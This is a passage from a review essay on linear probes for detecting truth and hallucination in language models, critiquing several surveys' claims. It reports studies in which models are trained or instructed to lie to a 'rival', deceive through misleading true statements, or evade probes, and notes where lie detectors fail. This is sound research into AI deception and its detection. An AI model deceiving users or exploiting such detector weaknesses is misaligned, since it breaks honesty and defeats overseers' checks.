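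In the resulting datasets, false statements often had lower perplexity than true ones, so a probe that tracked only sentence probability should do no better than chance. SAPLMA scored above chance. On Llama-2-7b, it averaged 74% on the new sentences when trained on the original ones and 77% when trained on sentences of the new kind, compared with about 83% on the original sentences for the same five topics. On OPT-6.7b, accuracy fell from about 72% on the original sentences to 65% and 64% under the two training setups.

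Most of the probe's advantage over guessing therefore remains when probability is no longer a clue. Accuracy may have fallen because SAPLMA used probability to some extent, or because the model finds plausible falsehoods harder to distinguish from facts. Some of the topics are also small, such as Llama's set of statements about animals, which has only 116 sentences.

Servedio and colleagues designed a second experiment in the same paper to test realistic text, but it is also relevant to confidence. They had each model answer each trivia question ten times and kept only the questions for which about half the answers were correct. SAPLMA's average accuracy was then 56% to 59% on Llama and 56% to 58% on OPT, depending on the layer.

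With this choice of questions, probes can't gain accuracy by estimating how hard a question is. They usually can, because hard questions get more wrong answers, but here each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones. SAPLMA did little better than guessing, which suggests that its success on a model's own answers elsewhere depends heavily on estimating difficulty. Yao and colleagues' question-only probe came within six points of their full method on biomedical questions, which supports the same interpretation.

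The result isn't conclusive, because both models are old and small and an automatic grader supplied the labels. SAPLMA also uses the last token of the text, while Orgad and colleagues got much better results from the tokens that contain the answer. Repeating the experiment with their probe would show whether that probe can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

### A prompt that asks for the wrong answer

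In most training data, the true answer is also the answer the prompt asks for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the consequences of this with a simple game. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1. When asked for the bit, the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
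| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On the ally's questions, the labels for truth are identical to the labels for the prescribed answer. A probe trained only on these questions therefore has the same weights whether the researcher means it to detect truth or the prescribed answer, and the training data can't show which one it detects. On the rival's questions the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

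Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every tested rival question falsely. At the last layer, a probe trained on the ally's questions had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on the rival's questions, averaged over three training runs, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The hidden states still contained information about truth, since a new probe trained on both kinds of question reached 1.000 for truth on the same states. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't mean that the model had learned to hide the truth. The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating truth from the prescribed answer.

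Identical labels don't determine which property a probe will track. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on the ally's questions scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on the rivals' questions. In a simpler version of the game with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally question correctly, but on the same rival questions one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

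The probe trained on both kinds of question can't be computing a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's identity, because no such sum gives the secret bit in all four rows of the table. But it might be detecting a copy of the bit, which is written in the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu used prompts in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. With these prompts, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was detectable by layer 4. This makes simple copying unlikely, though no model reliably deceived rivals in this version.

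Jayabahu also tested whether these directions affect the models' answers. On the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the better probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive, Jayabahu measured how often its answers to rivals were truthful when the bit was 1. Depending on the amount added, this rate ranged from 37% to 52% with the better probe's direction and from 16% to 93% with the ally-trained probe's. The direction that detected truth better had less effect on the output, which weakens any inference from a probe's high AUROC to the model's beliefs. However, adding the same vector in every trial may only have pushed the model towards one answer.

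This resembles Bürger and colleagues' finding about negation, but here the relevant factor is the speaker instead of the word "not". In both cases, the factor determines which way the direction points but does not vary in the training data.

### Role-play and honesty

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* predicts that future unsupervised methods will also struggle to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) look for the same problem, mostly in probes trained with labels. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Half of the dataset's 8,916 responses are truthful answers that the models gave as ordinary assistants.

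In one test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the character's prompt without using the answer. In a harder test, both the truthful and the false answer follow the character's prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with another property:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt contains wrong answers that earn points under a scoring rule, so the model is more likely to answer the next question wrongly.
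- **Character's belief:** The prompt describes someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express it.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format.

These are the AUROCs for ranking truthful answers above false ones on Llama-3.3-70B, for six of the ten probes:

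| What the probe was trained on | Own prompt | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple statements in a chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
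| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple statements plus questions with a forced wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probes in the first two rows use statements like Marks and Tegmark's, both affirmative and negated. Their scores on the likelihood test agree with earlier evidence that such probes don't simply track text probability. The compliance scores are much worse. All but the last probe in the table strongly favor a wrong answer in the right format over a correct answer in the wrong format.

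The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Some of its training prompts include an instruction to always answer incorrectly, so the true answer is neither the likely one nor the one that complies with the prompt. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising. The results with characters are better evidence, because the probe's training data contained no role-play. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

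Whether a probe should flag a character's false claim depends on the probe's purpose. A model playing an ancient astronomer isn't being dishonest in the ordinary sense when it says that the Sun goes round the Earth, but a user who wants facts still needs a warning. Von Klinski and colleagues count such an answer as a lie because it contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what it says as an ordinary assistant. They discard every question on which the default belief is wrong. Default belief therefore always matches the truth in their data, although the two differ when a model hallucinates because it holds a misconception. Even the best probe in the table could be tracking either one.

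A true statement can also be dishonest. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, finds that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. A probe that tracked truth perfectly shouldn't flag such statements, so missing them wouldn't be a fault in a hallucination detector.

*Did You Lie* comes closer to testing belief. Its 13 models trained to lie state their real beliefs in their written reasoning, so the researchers can compare those beliefs with the models' answers. Of the study's four detectors, only a judge that reads this reasoning stayed accurate on these models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. *Did You Lie* concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

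### When a second model finds the errors

People often describe successful probes as evidence that a model knows when it is wrong. This description needs more support if a probe on a second model detects the same errors.

*Grounding Probes* tests such a second model, or observer, on RAGTruth. The observer reads the source documents, the question and the finished response, and a linear classifier uses the observer's hidden states, averaged over the response. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 on responses from six other models, including GPT-4. In further tests, leaving one of the six models out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02.

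Asking the same observers whether the response contained anything unsupported gave only 0.418 to 0.728. The hidden states therefore contained information missing from the observers' answers, although the study tried only one untuned prompt. Li, Patel and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's answers and its hidden states, and took it as a sign of unused knowledge, but here the gap appears in a model that wrote none of the text.

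Much of the information needed to detect unsupported claims is in the text. A detector with 396 million parameters, trained directly on the words of RAGTruth responses, scored 0.864 on the same test. This isn't surprising, because an unsupported claim in this task is a mismatch between two texts that any reader can compare. The result is weaker evidence about questions that a model answers from memory. The study didn't test probes on the hidden states of the models that wrote the responses, so it can't show whether those probes would have done better.

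Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, do make this comparison. They try to locate the first token of each hallucinated passage in Mistral-7B's answers, using either Mistral's own hidden states or those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They measure performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events. Random guessing scores 0.005 because only about 1 token in 200 begins a hallucination.

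| Classifier | Mistral's own hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with sequence rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with sequence rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller observer does better with three of the five classifiers, including the one with the highest score overall. But the test set contains only 57 of these first tokens, and the results come from a single run. The results show only that Mistral's own hidden states had no clear advantage, not that observers are generally better.

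Such results are less strange given how transformers work. The hidden state at a given token depends on the model's weights and the text up to that token, regardless of who wrote the text. When a researcher runs a finished answer through the model that wrote it, the model processes the text just as another model reading it would. It differs from that other model only in its weights, which determine what it has learned and where its knowledge has gaps.

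An observer model could therefore succeed because it learned the fact that the author model got wrong, in which case its success is not evidence about the author model. It could also succeed because it has similar gaps in what it learned, so the same obscure names are unfamiliar to both models. The author model's hidden states might then contain a sign that a name is unfamiliar, which is weaker than a sign that a particular answer is false.

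Neither study refutes the claim that models have information about their own errors. But they remove one argument for calling it self-knowledge, because probes can also detect errors from the hidden states of models that didn't write the answer. Better evidence of self-knowledge would be a probe on the answering model's hidden states that consistently beat probes on equally capable observer models, using the same answers and labels and no source documents.

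### Which readings remain

Three separate controls show that text probability alone can't explain the probes trained on simple factual statements. But the probe trained on facts after honest or dishonest instructions scored 0.40 on the likelihood test, so probability may be a large part of what it measures.

If a probe's training data never separate the prescribed answer from the truth, the probe may track the prescribed answer instead. This applies to most hallucination detectors trained on a model's ordinary answers, because the prompts nearly always ask for the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe shows that suitable training data can rule out this possibility, and largely rule out that the probe tracks a character's belief. Quirks of a particular dataset are harder to rule out, because researchers can only test for the ones they think of.

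Confidence is still a strong candidate for what the direction represents in probes trained on a model's own answers. Servedio and colleagues' results suggest that SAPLMA worked poorly when it could not use question difficulty as a clue, and none of the later studies controls for difficulty in this way. Probes on simple supplied statements are less likely to be detecting confidence, because there is no question whose difficulty they could use.

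The evidence that the probed direction represents what the model believes is incomplete. Some directions are accurate across many subjects, and shifting a model's activations along them can change whether it labels a statement true. But researchers have mostly tested whether models use these directions by asking for such labels, and Jayabahu's best truth direction had little effect on the model's output. The safest description is that the probed direction contains information that correlates with truth on facts the model has learned.

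To help determine whether a probe measures truth or the model's belief, researchers could test it on false claims that the model repeats in every sample and relies on in related answers. If the probe labeled these claims false, it couldn't be measuring the model's belief. If it labeled them true, it might be measuring belief or confidence, and it would miss the same errors that repeated sampling misses.

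## Do hallucination surveys report the failures and the dispute over meaning?

A survey usefully reports probe failures if it names a study in which a particular probe did worse on unfamiliar material. Readers learn little from a general remark that detectors may not generalize, because that's true of almost any trained classifier. A survey reports the dispute over what probes measure if it raises the possibility that an accurate probe measures something other than truth or the model's belief.

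| Survey | Names a study of poor transfer? | Questions what probes measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, Levinstein and Herrmann, in the chapter on future research | Yes, in the same chapter, but an earlier chapter treats the model's "internal belief" as established |
| Alansari and Luqman | No, only general warnings | No, and a conflict with the model's "internal beliefs" appears among the causes of hallucination |
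| Lamba and colleagues | No | No |

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* cites Orgad and colleagues on the difficulty of generalization, but it does so in its passages on reducing hallucinations, where someone looking for a detector could easily miss the citation. Alansari and Luqman mark *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* and Qi and colleagues' survey as stating limitations and future directions. They mark ten of the eleven earlier surveys in their comparison the same way, so the mark doesn't show whether any of those limitations concern probes.

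### Three claims about the same papers

Huang and colleagues refer to research on probes in three chapters of their survey, but not in the chapter on detection, where most people would look first.

| Chapter | Claim about the model's activations | Wording | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes, page 11 | They contain an internal belief about truthfulness | Studies "have demonstrated" it | None |
| Mitigation, page 24 | They contain structures related to factuality | Some studies "posit" it | None |
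| Future research, page 34 | They contain structures related to beliefs about truthfulness | A line of work "has revealed" it | Levinstein and Herrmann's results |

Burns and colleagues' paper on contrast-consistent search is cited for all three claims, although they differ in strength, since positing something means assuming it and demonstrating it means settling the matter. The paper's results are evidence that the hidden states contain usable information, but a belief is only one possible explanation for that information.

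For two of the claims, Huang and colleagues also cite *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, a 2022 paper whose title mentions neither truth nor belief, so the citations make the support look broader than it is.

The claim about belief matters because Huang and colleagues base a category of hallucination on it. They say that a model trained on human feedback sometimes gives an answer that departs from its internal belief to please the people who rate it. They call this belief misalignment and treat sycophancy as its usual form. The only evidence they give for internal beliefs is two papers, one by Burns and colleagues and one by Azaria and Mitchell.

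Researchers can study sycophancy without that evidence. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when the user first says they think it's Sydney. Researchers can tell from the change that the user's opinion influenced the output, without reading the model's hidden states. Whether the model still believed in some sense that the answer was Canberra is a separate question.

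One of the remedies in the survey doesn't depend on a truth direction either. Researchers take pairs of prompts, one sycophantic and one not, and average the differences between their activations. Subtracting the resulting vector from the model's activations while it writes can make its answers less sycophantic. The vector represents whatever separates the two kinds of prompt, which needn't be the model's belief.

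In a later survey, Alansari and Luqman divide these problems into the same two categories, capability misalignment and belief misalignment, and cite Huang and colleagues for the first. They define belief misalignment as a gap between a model's output and its "internal beliefs or knowledge learned from pretraining". In that passage, they don't mention the doubt about whether researchers can detect such beliefs.

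In their survey, Huang and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann's results as evidence that lie detectors for language models are not yet fully reliable. They add that the methods of Burns and colleagues and of Azaria and Mitchell "do not adequately generalize", and conclude that probing a model's beliefs needs further research. This caveat appears on the last page of the main text, in a passage about whether models recognize the limits of their own knowledge.

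This is a fair but mild summary of the results for SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's probe. It fits contrast-consistent search less well, because it describes the problem as a failure to generalize, when the problem was what the method measured.

Huang and colleagues also mention that Levinstein and Herrmann used conceptual tools, but leave out the argument that labelled data can't settle whether a probe detects truth. Without that argument, a reader could easily conclude that a larger and more varied training set would answer the question.

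It isn't clear why the chapters disagree. Levinstein and Herrmann's paper came out in July 2023, four months before the first version of the survey, so the criticism was available from the start. One of the survey's examples refers to an event of July 2024, so its authors were still revising it at least eight months after the first version. There are eleven of them, and different people may have written the passages at different times, but this is only a guess.

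Readers will learn that the methods are in doubt only if they read as far as the open problems. The discussion of sycophancy reports that studies have found a model's beliefs in its activations. The mitigation chapter carefully describes *Inference-Time Intervention* as shifting activations along a "truth-correlated direction", but it doesn't mention that such directions can fail on new data.

### Warnings without cases

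Alansari and Luqman write much more about hidden-state methods, and they comment favourably on transfer when describing individual detectors. They credit PRISM with "good domain generalization" and the uncertainty heads with "strong generalization across domains and languages". They call HaMI, which selects an answer's most suspicious tokens, "robust and generalizable".

These descriptions leave out the training and test data, so readers can't tell what kind of domain change the detector has handled. In PRISM's main test, the new domains were other topics from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, with sentences in the same style. Moving to a hospital's notes would be a much larger change.

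Alansari and Luqman are more critical in their section on the challenges of detection. They write that learning-based methods "can generalize to a wide range of hallucination types", but two sentences later they warn that models trained on specific tasks or synthetic data "may not generalize well to unseen hallucination types or out-of-domain tasks". Both statements could be true of different methods or different changes in the data, but the section has no examples that would help a reader reconcile them.

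The sources they name in connection with these problems aren't about truthfulness probes:

| Problem | Named source | What the source's method uses |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised detectors may not generalize across domains | Lookback Lens | Attention to the prompt and to the model's own output |
| The choice of layer or attention head affects performance | Oblovatny and colleagues | Selected attention heads |
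| Differences in training and prompting stand in the way of a universal detector | LapEigvals | Spectral features of attention maps |

Detectors that use attention patterns may fail on new data for different reasons than a classifier of hidden states, so these sources can't show how well a probe would perform there. Alansari and Luqman also warn that embedding-based methods can get worse on out-of-domain data, rare linguistic phenomena and languages with little training data. They cite a source for this warning but don't describe the experiment or say how much performance dropped.

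The size of the drop in performance matters to someone choosing a detector. The warning "may not generalize well" covers both the linear probe that fell to chance on SQuAD and the QAOD probe that lost only about two points on biomedical questions. Readers might therefore reject a probe that would have worked or, if they had already decided to use one, treat the warning as a routine disclaimer.

Elsewhere in the survey, Alansari and Luqman describe the kind of failure that affects probes. Among the causes of hallucination, they discuss shortcut learning, in which a model relies on superficial patterns that hold in its training data but not in other text. One of their examples is the word "not", which is also involved in the best-documented failures of SAPLMA and contrast-consistent search. But the survey discusses shortcuts only as a weakness of language models, not of the classifiers meant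 to detect their errors.

The survey doesn't directly question what probes measure, but one of its comments depends on the answer. It says that methods relying on internal representations instead of outside evidence also struggle when a model is wrong with high confidence. This would follow if the methods measured confidence rather than truth. The survey therefore takes a position on a disputed question without mentioning the dispute, and it gives no source for the comment.

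Alansari and Luqman also write that signals from attention or embeddings tend to be more informative for summaries and questions about a supplied document than for open-domain questions. This is plausible, since a mismatch with a source may show up in how the model processes that source. But extending the claim to trained probes would require evidence. In Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark, SAPLMA did better on question answering than any detector did on summaries of news articles.

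To deal with poor transfer, they recommend adapting several methods to the language model and the task, which they admit makes deployment harder. This advice is sensible and agrees with the finding that labels from the target dataset usually help. But it applies equally to all detectors, even though a probe may need new labelled answers when the subject changes and semantic entropy has no classifier to retrain.

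### "Very dependable"

Lamba and colleagues say the least about either problem. Their entry on analysing a model's internal states cites one paper, Azaria and Mitchell's, and presents the approach as a way to expose faults that aren't visible in the output. They don't warn that its results may not carry over to other data. Their 138 references don't include Burns and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann, or any of the transfer studies.

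They are more enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, which they call "very dependable" in sensitive areas such as healthcare and law because it reveals the circuits behind an error as well as the error itself. The entry cites two 2024 papers, one on quantitative AI safety and one on vulnerabilities in language models. Neither title mentions hallucination, medicine or law.

Explaining one error does not show that a method can detect errors reliably. If replacing a hidden state corrects a model's wrong answer about a drug dose, that is good evidence that the hidden state contributed to the wrong answer. A hospital would also need to know how many other wrong doses the method would find and how many correct ones it would wrongly flag. Lamba and colleagues do not report these figures.

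The surveys note that general benchmarks such as TruthfulQA can miss errors in specialized fields, that consistency checks may work less well in open-ended conversation, and that confidence scores aren't adequate on their own. They give no comparable warnings about methods that examine a model's internal computation, although these methods are probably the hardest for a newcomer to judge.

The survey's layout may have contributed to this. Lamba and colleagues compare 11 ways to reduce hallucinations and 10 ways to prevent them in tables with a column for limitations. Several of the limitations they list concern transfer. For example, they write that a form of adversarial training tested on images may not carry over fully to language, and that prompt engineering is sensitive to the prompt's style and the model family. For detection, they instead use a diagram that links each method to the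 signal it uses but doesn't list limitations. A limitations column would at least have required an entry for internal state analysis.

### Why the evidence might be missing

Timing explains some of the omissions. *Siren's Song* appeared in September 2023, two months after Levinstein and Herrmann's paper and before most of the other studies of transfer. Huang and colleagues were still revising their survey in the second half of 2024, which was too early to include work from 2025. But their reference list also leaves out *The Geometry of Truth*, though it came out in 2023 and deals with both transfer and the difference between truth and probable text.

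Timing is a weaker explanation for the omissions in the two later surveys. Lamba and colleagues searched for papers published between 2020 and 2025, a period that includes Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism, Orgad and colleagues' ten-dataset test, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, and Dubanowska and colleagues' study of RAGTruth. Alansari and Luqman revised their survey to include work from 2026, so these studies were available to them too.

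Search terms are another possible cause. Lamba and colleagues searched for phrases about hallucination and reliability, which could miss papers with titles such as *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*.

This is an inference, and some evidence counts against it. Google Scholar, one of the four databases Lamba and colleagues used, searches more than titles. The study by Dubanowska and colleagues is missing even though its title includes "Hallucination Detectors". Lamba and colleagues also found *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, whose title doesn't mention hallucination. They checked the reference lists of highly cited articles as well, which should have made the choice of search terms less important.

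The later steps of the selection removed many more papers:

| Step | Papers removed | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Initial search | | 157 |
| Titles and abstracts | 45 | 112 |
| Duplicates | 7 | 105 |
| Language | 5 | 100 |
| No access to the full text | 58 | 42 |
| Full reading | 12 | 30 |

About 19% of the initial papers made it into the final set of 30. At that rate, if the search had found ten papers on the weaknesses of probes, about two would have remained. Lack of access was the most common reason for exclusion and removed more than half of the 112 papers that passed the first screening. But it probably didn't remove many papers on probes, since researchers in this field usually post free preprints. The reference list is also much longer than the final set, so an excluded paper could still have appeared in the discussion.

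The way Lamba and colleagues classify papers may be a better explanation. They sort each one by whether it explains a cause of hallucination, detects hallucinations, reduces them or prevents them. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* shows that two existing detectors don't work as hoped. It would meet their requirement for empirical analysis, but it has no obvious place in the scheme. They also chose studies to represent the major techniques, and often list only one per technique in their tables, so the paper that introduces a detector is a more natural choice than a later one that criticizes it.

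The other two surveys have a similar structure. Both arrange their detection chapters by type of method, and criticism that isn't itself a method tends to end up in a separate passage on challenges or future research. This would explain why Huang and colleagues put Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism in their last chapter, 23 pages after the claim it addresses. This too is an inference, since none of the authors gives it as a reason. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Alansari and Luqman have a section on how they selected papers, which makes their omissions harder to explain. Lamba and colleagues deserve credit for publishing their selection procedure and acknowledging that it may miss specialized techniques.

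### How far breadth is a defence

A possible defence of the surveys is that probes are a small part of their subject. Huang and colleagues cover causes, detection, benchmarks, remedies, retrieval and vision-language models in 58 pages, with nearly 400 references, so they can give most papers only a sentence or two. A reader who wants to know how a detector behaves on a particular kind of data would do better to consult the original paper or a benchmark.

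They could also say that surveys are meant to summarize the literature, not to judge it. Azaria and Mitchell titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", so a survey that reports evidence of an internal belief is following its source. Checking such claims independently would mean running new experiments, and few survey authors have the time or computing power to do that for every method.

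Both points have some force, but Huang and colleagues don't apply them consistently. Their detection chapter leaves out probes but discusses classifiers that compare a text with its source. They warn that the training data for these classifiers often differ from the texts they are used on, and cite a study of the mismatch. They also report that some methods for editing a model's knowledge generalize poorly, and that older detection benchmarks, built on the output of weaker models, may not show how well detectors work. These are all judgements about transfer or measurement, and each takes only a sentence or two.

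A summary of the literature on SAPLMA is incomplete if it reports the original scores but omits Levinstein and Herrmann's critical results. Huang and colleagues needed only two sentences for the caveat, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. They could have written "suggested" instead of "demonstrated" on page 11 without lengthening the survey, and a cross-reference there would have led readers to the criticism on page 34.

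## Do reviews of honesty, uncertainty and interpretability treat probes more critically?

Some of these reviews treat probes more critically, but each covers only part of the problem. The sharpest criticism of probing as a method dates from 2021, before the main truthfulness probes existed. A 2024 survey of honesty mentions poor transfer where it discusses the probes, but takes their accuracy as a sign that models have self-knowledge. A 2026 survey of uncertainty sorts probes by the source of their labels and measures what hidden states add beyond the output. The related-work sections of recent research papers are a better guide to the evidence on transfer than any of the hallucination surveys.

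### Memorization and control tasks

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the use of probes to find out what language models represent. Most of the examples concern grammar, such as whether a hidden state reveals a word's part of speech. The review doesn't cover truth, but its objections to probing apply to any classifier trained on hidden states. Belinkov later co-authored Orgad's *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, which is about truthfulness.

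One objection is that a probe's accuracy may tell us more about the probe than about the model, because a large probe can memorize its training data. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. The result goes into a measure called selectivity:

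selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe is 95% accurate on the real task and 70% on the control task, while a neural network reaches 97% and 92%. The network's selectivity, the gap between its two accuracies, is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe, so memorization could explain most of its success. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear ones low selectivity. This is a reason for caution about SAPLMA, whose network has far more parameters than it had training sentences.

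Belinkov adds that it's less clear how to use control tasks for whole sentences. Control tasks work for words because the same words appear in the training and test data, so a probe can score well by memorizing their labels. Test statements are usually new, so a probe trained on random labels would score about 50% on them whatever its size, and the control would reveal nothing. Control tasks could still work where particular items recur. In Li, Ma and Wang's cybersecurity data, for example, the same catalogue codes appear in training and testing. Giving each code a random label would show how much of a probe's score could come from recognizing codes.

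Another control is to train the probe on a model with random weights. Belinkov notes that in studies of grammar, probes can extract a good deal of information even from random models. When Bao and colleagues ran this control on statements about animals, their probes' accuracy fell almost to chance, so truthfulness probes pass this check more easily than many older probes did.

A third control compares the hidden state with a simplified version of itself:

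gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

Here z is the property of interest, h is the hidden state, and c is any function of h. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If c is the step that turns the last hidden state into token probabilities, the gain is the information about truth in the hidden state that is missing from those probabilities. Li, Ma and Wang's comparison uses the same idea, but with AUROC instead of mutual information and a much richer output baseline. Belinkov doesn't discuss this use. The baselines in the review are guesses of the most common label, simpler word vectors and random models, because the aim is to study representations, not to catch errors.

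### Information the model may not use

According to Belinkov, a main limitation of probing is that researchers train the probe and the model separately. A successful probe shows that the hidden states correlate with a property, but the model may not rely on that property to produce its output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this by training models on data in which a property had the same value in every example. If every training sentence is in the past tense, for instance, tense can't help the model with its task, so the model doesn't need to encode it. Probes could still learn to predict such properties from the hidden states. Repeating the experiment for truth would be hard because it would require training a language model on text whose statements were all true or all false.

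Researchers can also change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Belinkov describes two such studies that reached different conclusions. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's hidden states, which made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes and deleted each direction the probes found. Removing the properties that probes detected most accurately did not always do the most damage to the model's predictions, so they concluded that probes don't always find features the model uses.

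Both outcomes have since appeared in work on truth. Marks and Tegmark could change a model's true-or-false judgments by moving its hidden states along a probed direction, while Jayabahu's most accurate direction had little effect on the answers. Belinkov's review had raised the right question, whether a model uses what a probe detects, before anyone built the main truthfulness probes.

Belinkov's review is less helpful on transfer. Belinkov points out that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for a task, and that researchers have barely studied how the choice of probing dataset affects results. But the closing advice covers controls, baselines, probe complexity and interventions, not testing the probe on a second dataset.

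Later authors have made limited use of these warnings. The honesty survey below and Poulis and colleagues both cite Belinkov when defining probing. Ying and colleagues cite Belinkov's review as early evidence that classifiers can predict linguistic properties and factual knowledge. None of them mentions control tasks in those passages.

### Honesty

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, call a model honest if it recognizes what it knows and expresses this faithfully. They discuss probes alongside retraining methods as ways to improve a model's self-knowledge, which is slightly odd because a probe doesn't change the model.

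Their account of transfer is short, but it usefully covers the method, the problem and a partial remedy within a few lines, while Huang and colleagues' survey puts them in separate chapters. They report SAPLMA's accuracy, Marks and Tegmark's linear structure and Ji and colleagues' predictions from the question alone. In the next sentence they warn that probes have a limited ability to generalize, citing Levinstein and Herrmann. They then cite *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* for the improvement from training on 40 datasets. But the paragraph has no figures to show how large the failure or the improvement is.

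Li, Yang and colleagues also report criticism of contrast-consistent search, which they describe as sensitive to prompts and not very accurate. Both points are correct, but they suggest a performance problem that a better prompt or more data might fix. The papers they cite for these points, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, both showed that the method can learn a feature other than truth.

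They leave that out and conclude that the strong performance of probes "suggests that LLMs inherently possess self-knowledge". Accuracy alone doesn't support this, as Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued. The later studies that detected one model's errors from a second model's hidden states weaken the inference further, though no survey from 2024 could have included them.

These reviews treat output-level methods more critically than probes. They raise the concern that a model stating its confidence in words may be imitating how people express confidence, and that the stated figure may not reflect anything in its internal representation. They don't raise the latter doubt about a probe's score.

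In their chapter on future work, they describe a disagreement over whether honesty means giving accurate information or expressing one's own beliefs. The same distinction separates probes for truth from probes for belief, but they don't apply it to probes. Instead, they suggest that researchers could use a model's internal knowledge, as well as its answers, to decide which questions it can answer. Anyone who used a probe for this would first have to show that the probe measures knowledge.

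### Uncertainty

Surveys of uncertainty estimation have a practical reason to cover probes, because a probe's score is one way to decide when a system should decline to answer. Many of these surveys sort methods in ways that make probes hard to identify. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the categories of input, reasoning, parameter and prediction uncertainty. These describe where uncertainty comes from, so they don't separate methods that use hidden states from methods that use text.

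*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the part of the model's computation they read: the updates made by attention and feed-forward layers, hidden states, token probabilities, or the meanings of answers. This solves several of the problems in the hallucination surveys. Hidden-state methods get their own section, and token probabilities don't count as internal states. The section separates probes by whether their labels come from reference answers, a language model's judgement, or another detector's score, so readers can easily see that SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes learn from different kinds of labels.

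Some entries are still unreliable. Liang and colleagues say prompt embedding probes read only the prompt's hidden states, which is true of one version of the method but not the main one. Their tables list each method's access requirements, target and type of score, but have no column for whether anyone tested it on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

The survey doesn't consistently separate correctness from uncertainty. It calls a method a surrogate if the method reads one part of the computation to estimate uncertainty at another, and by its count 34 of the 41 hidden-state methods are surrogates. Semantic entropy probes clearly fit this definition. But the survey also classes SAPLMA as a surrogate for uncertainty about meaning, because SAPLMA's labels record whether a statement is correct. Correctness and uncertainty differ, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. The survey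 draws this distinction elsewhere, where it says that uncertainty has no ground truth and that correctness is only one target for testing it.

#### What hidden states add

The survey also contains an experiment, which bears on the comparison between probes and output-level methods. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct. They started with features from the meanings of the model's answer and 20 further samples, then added token probabilities, and then hidden states. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

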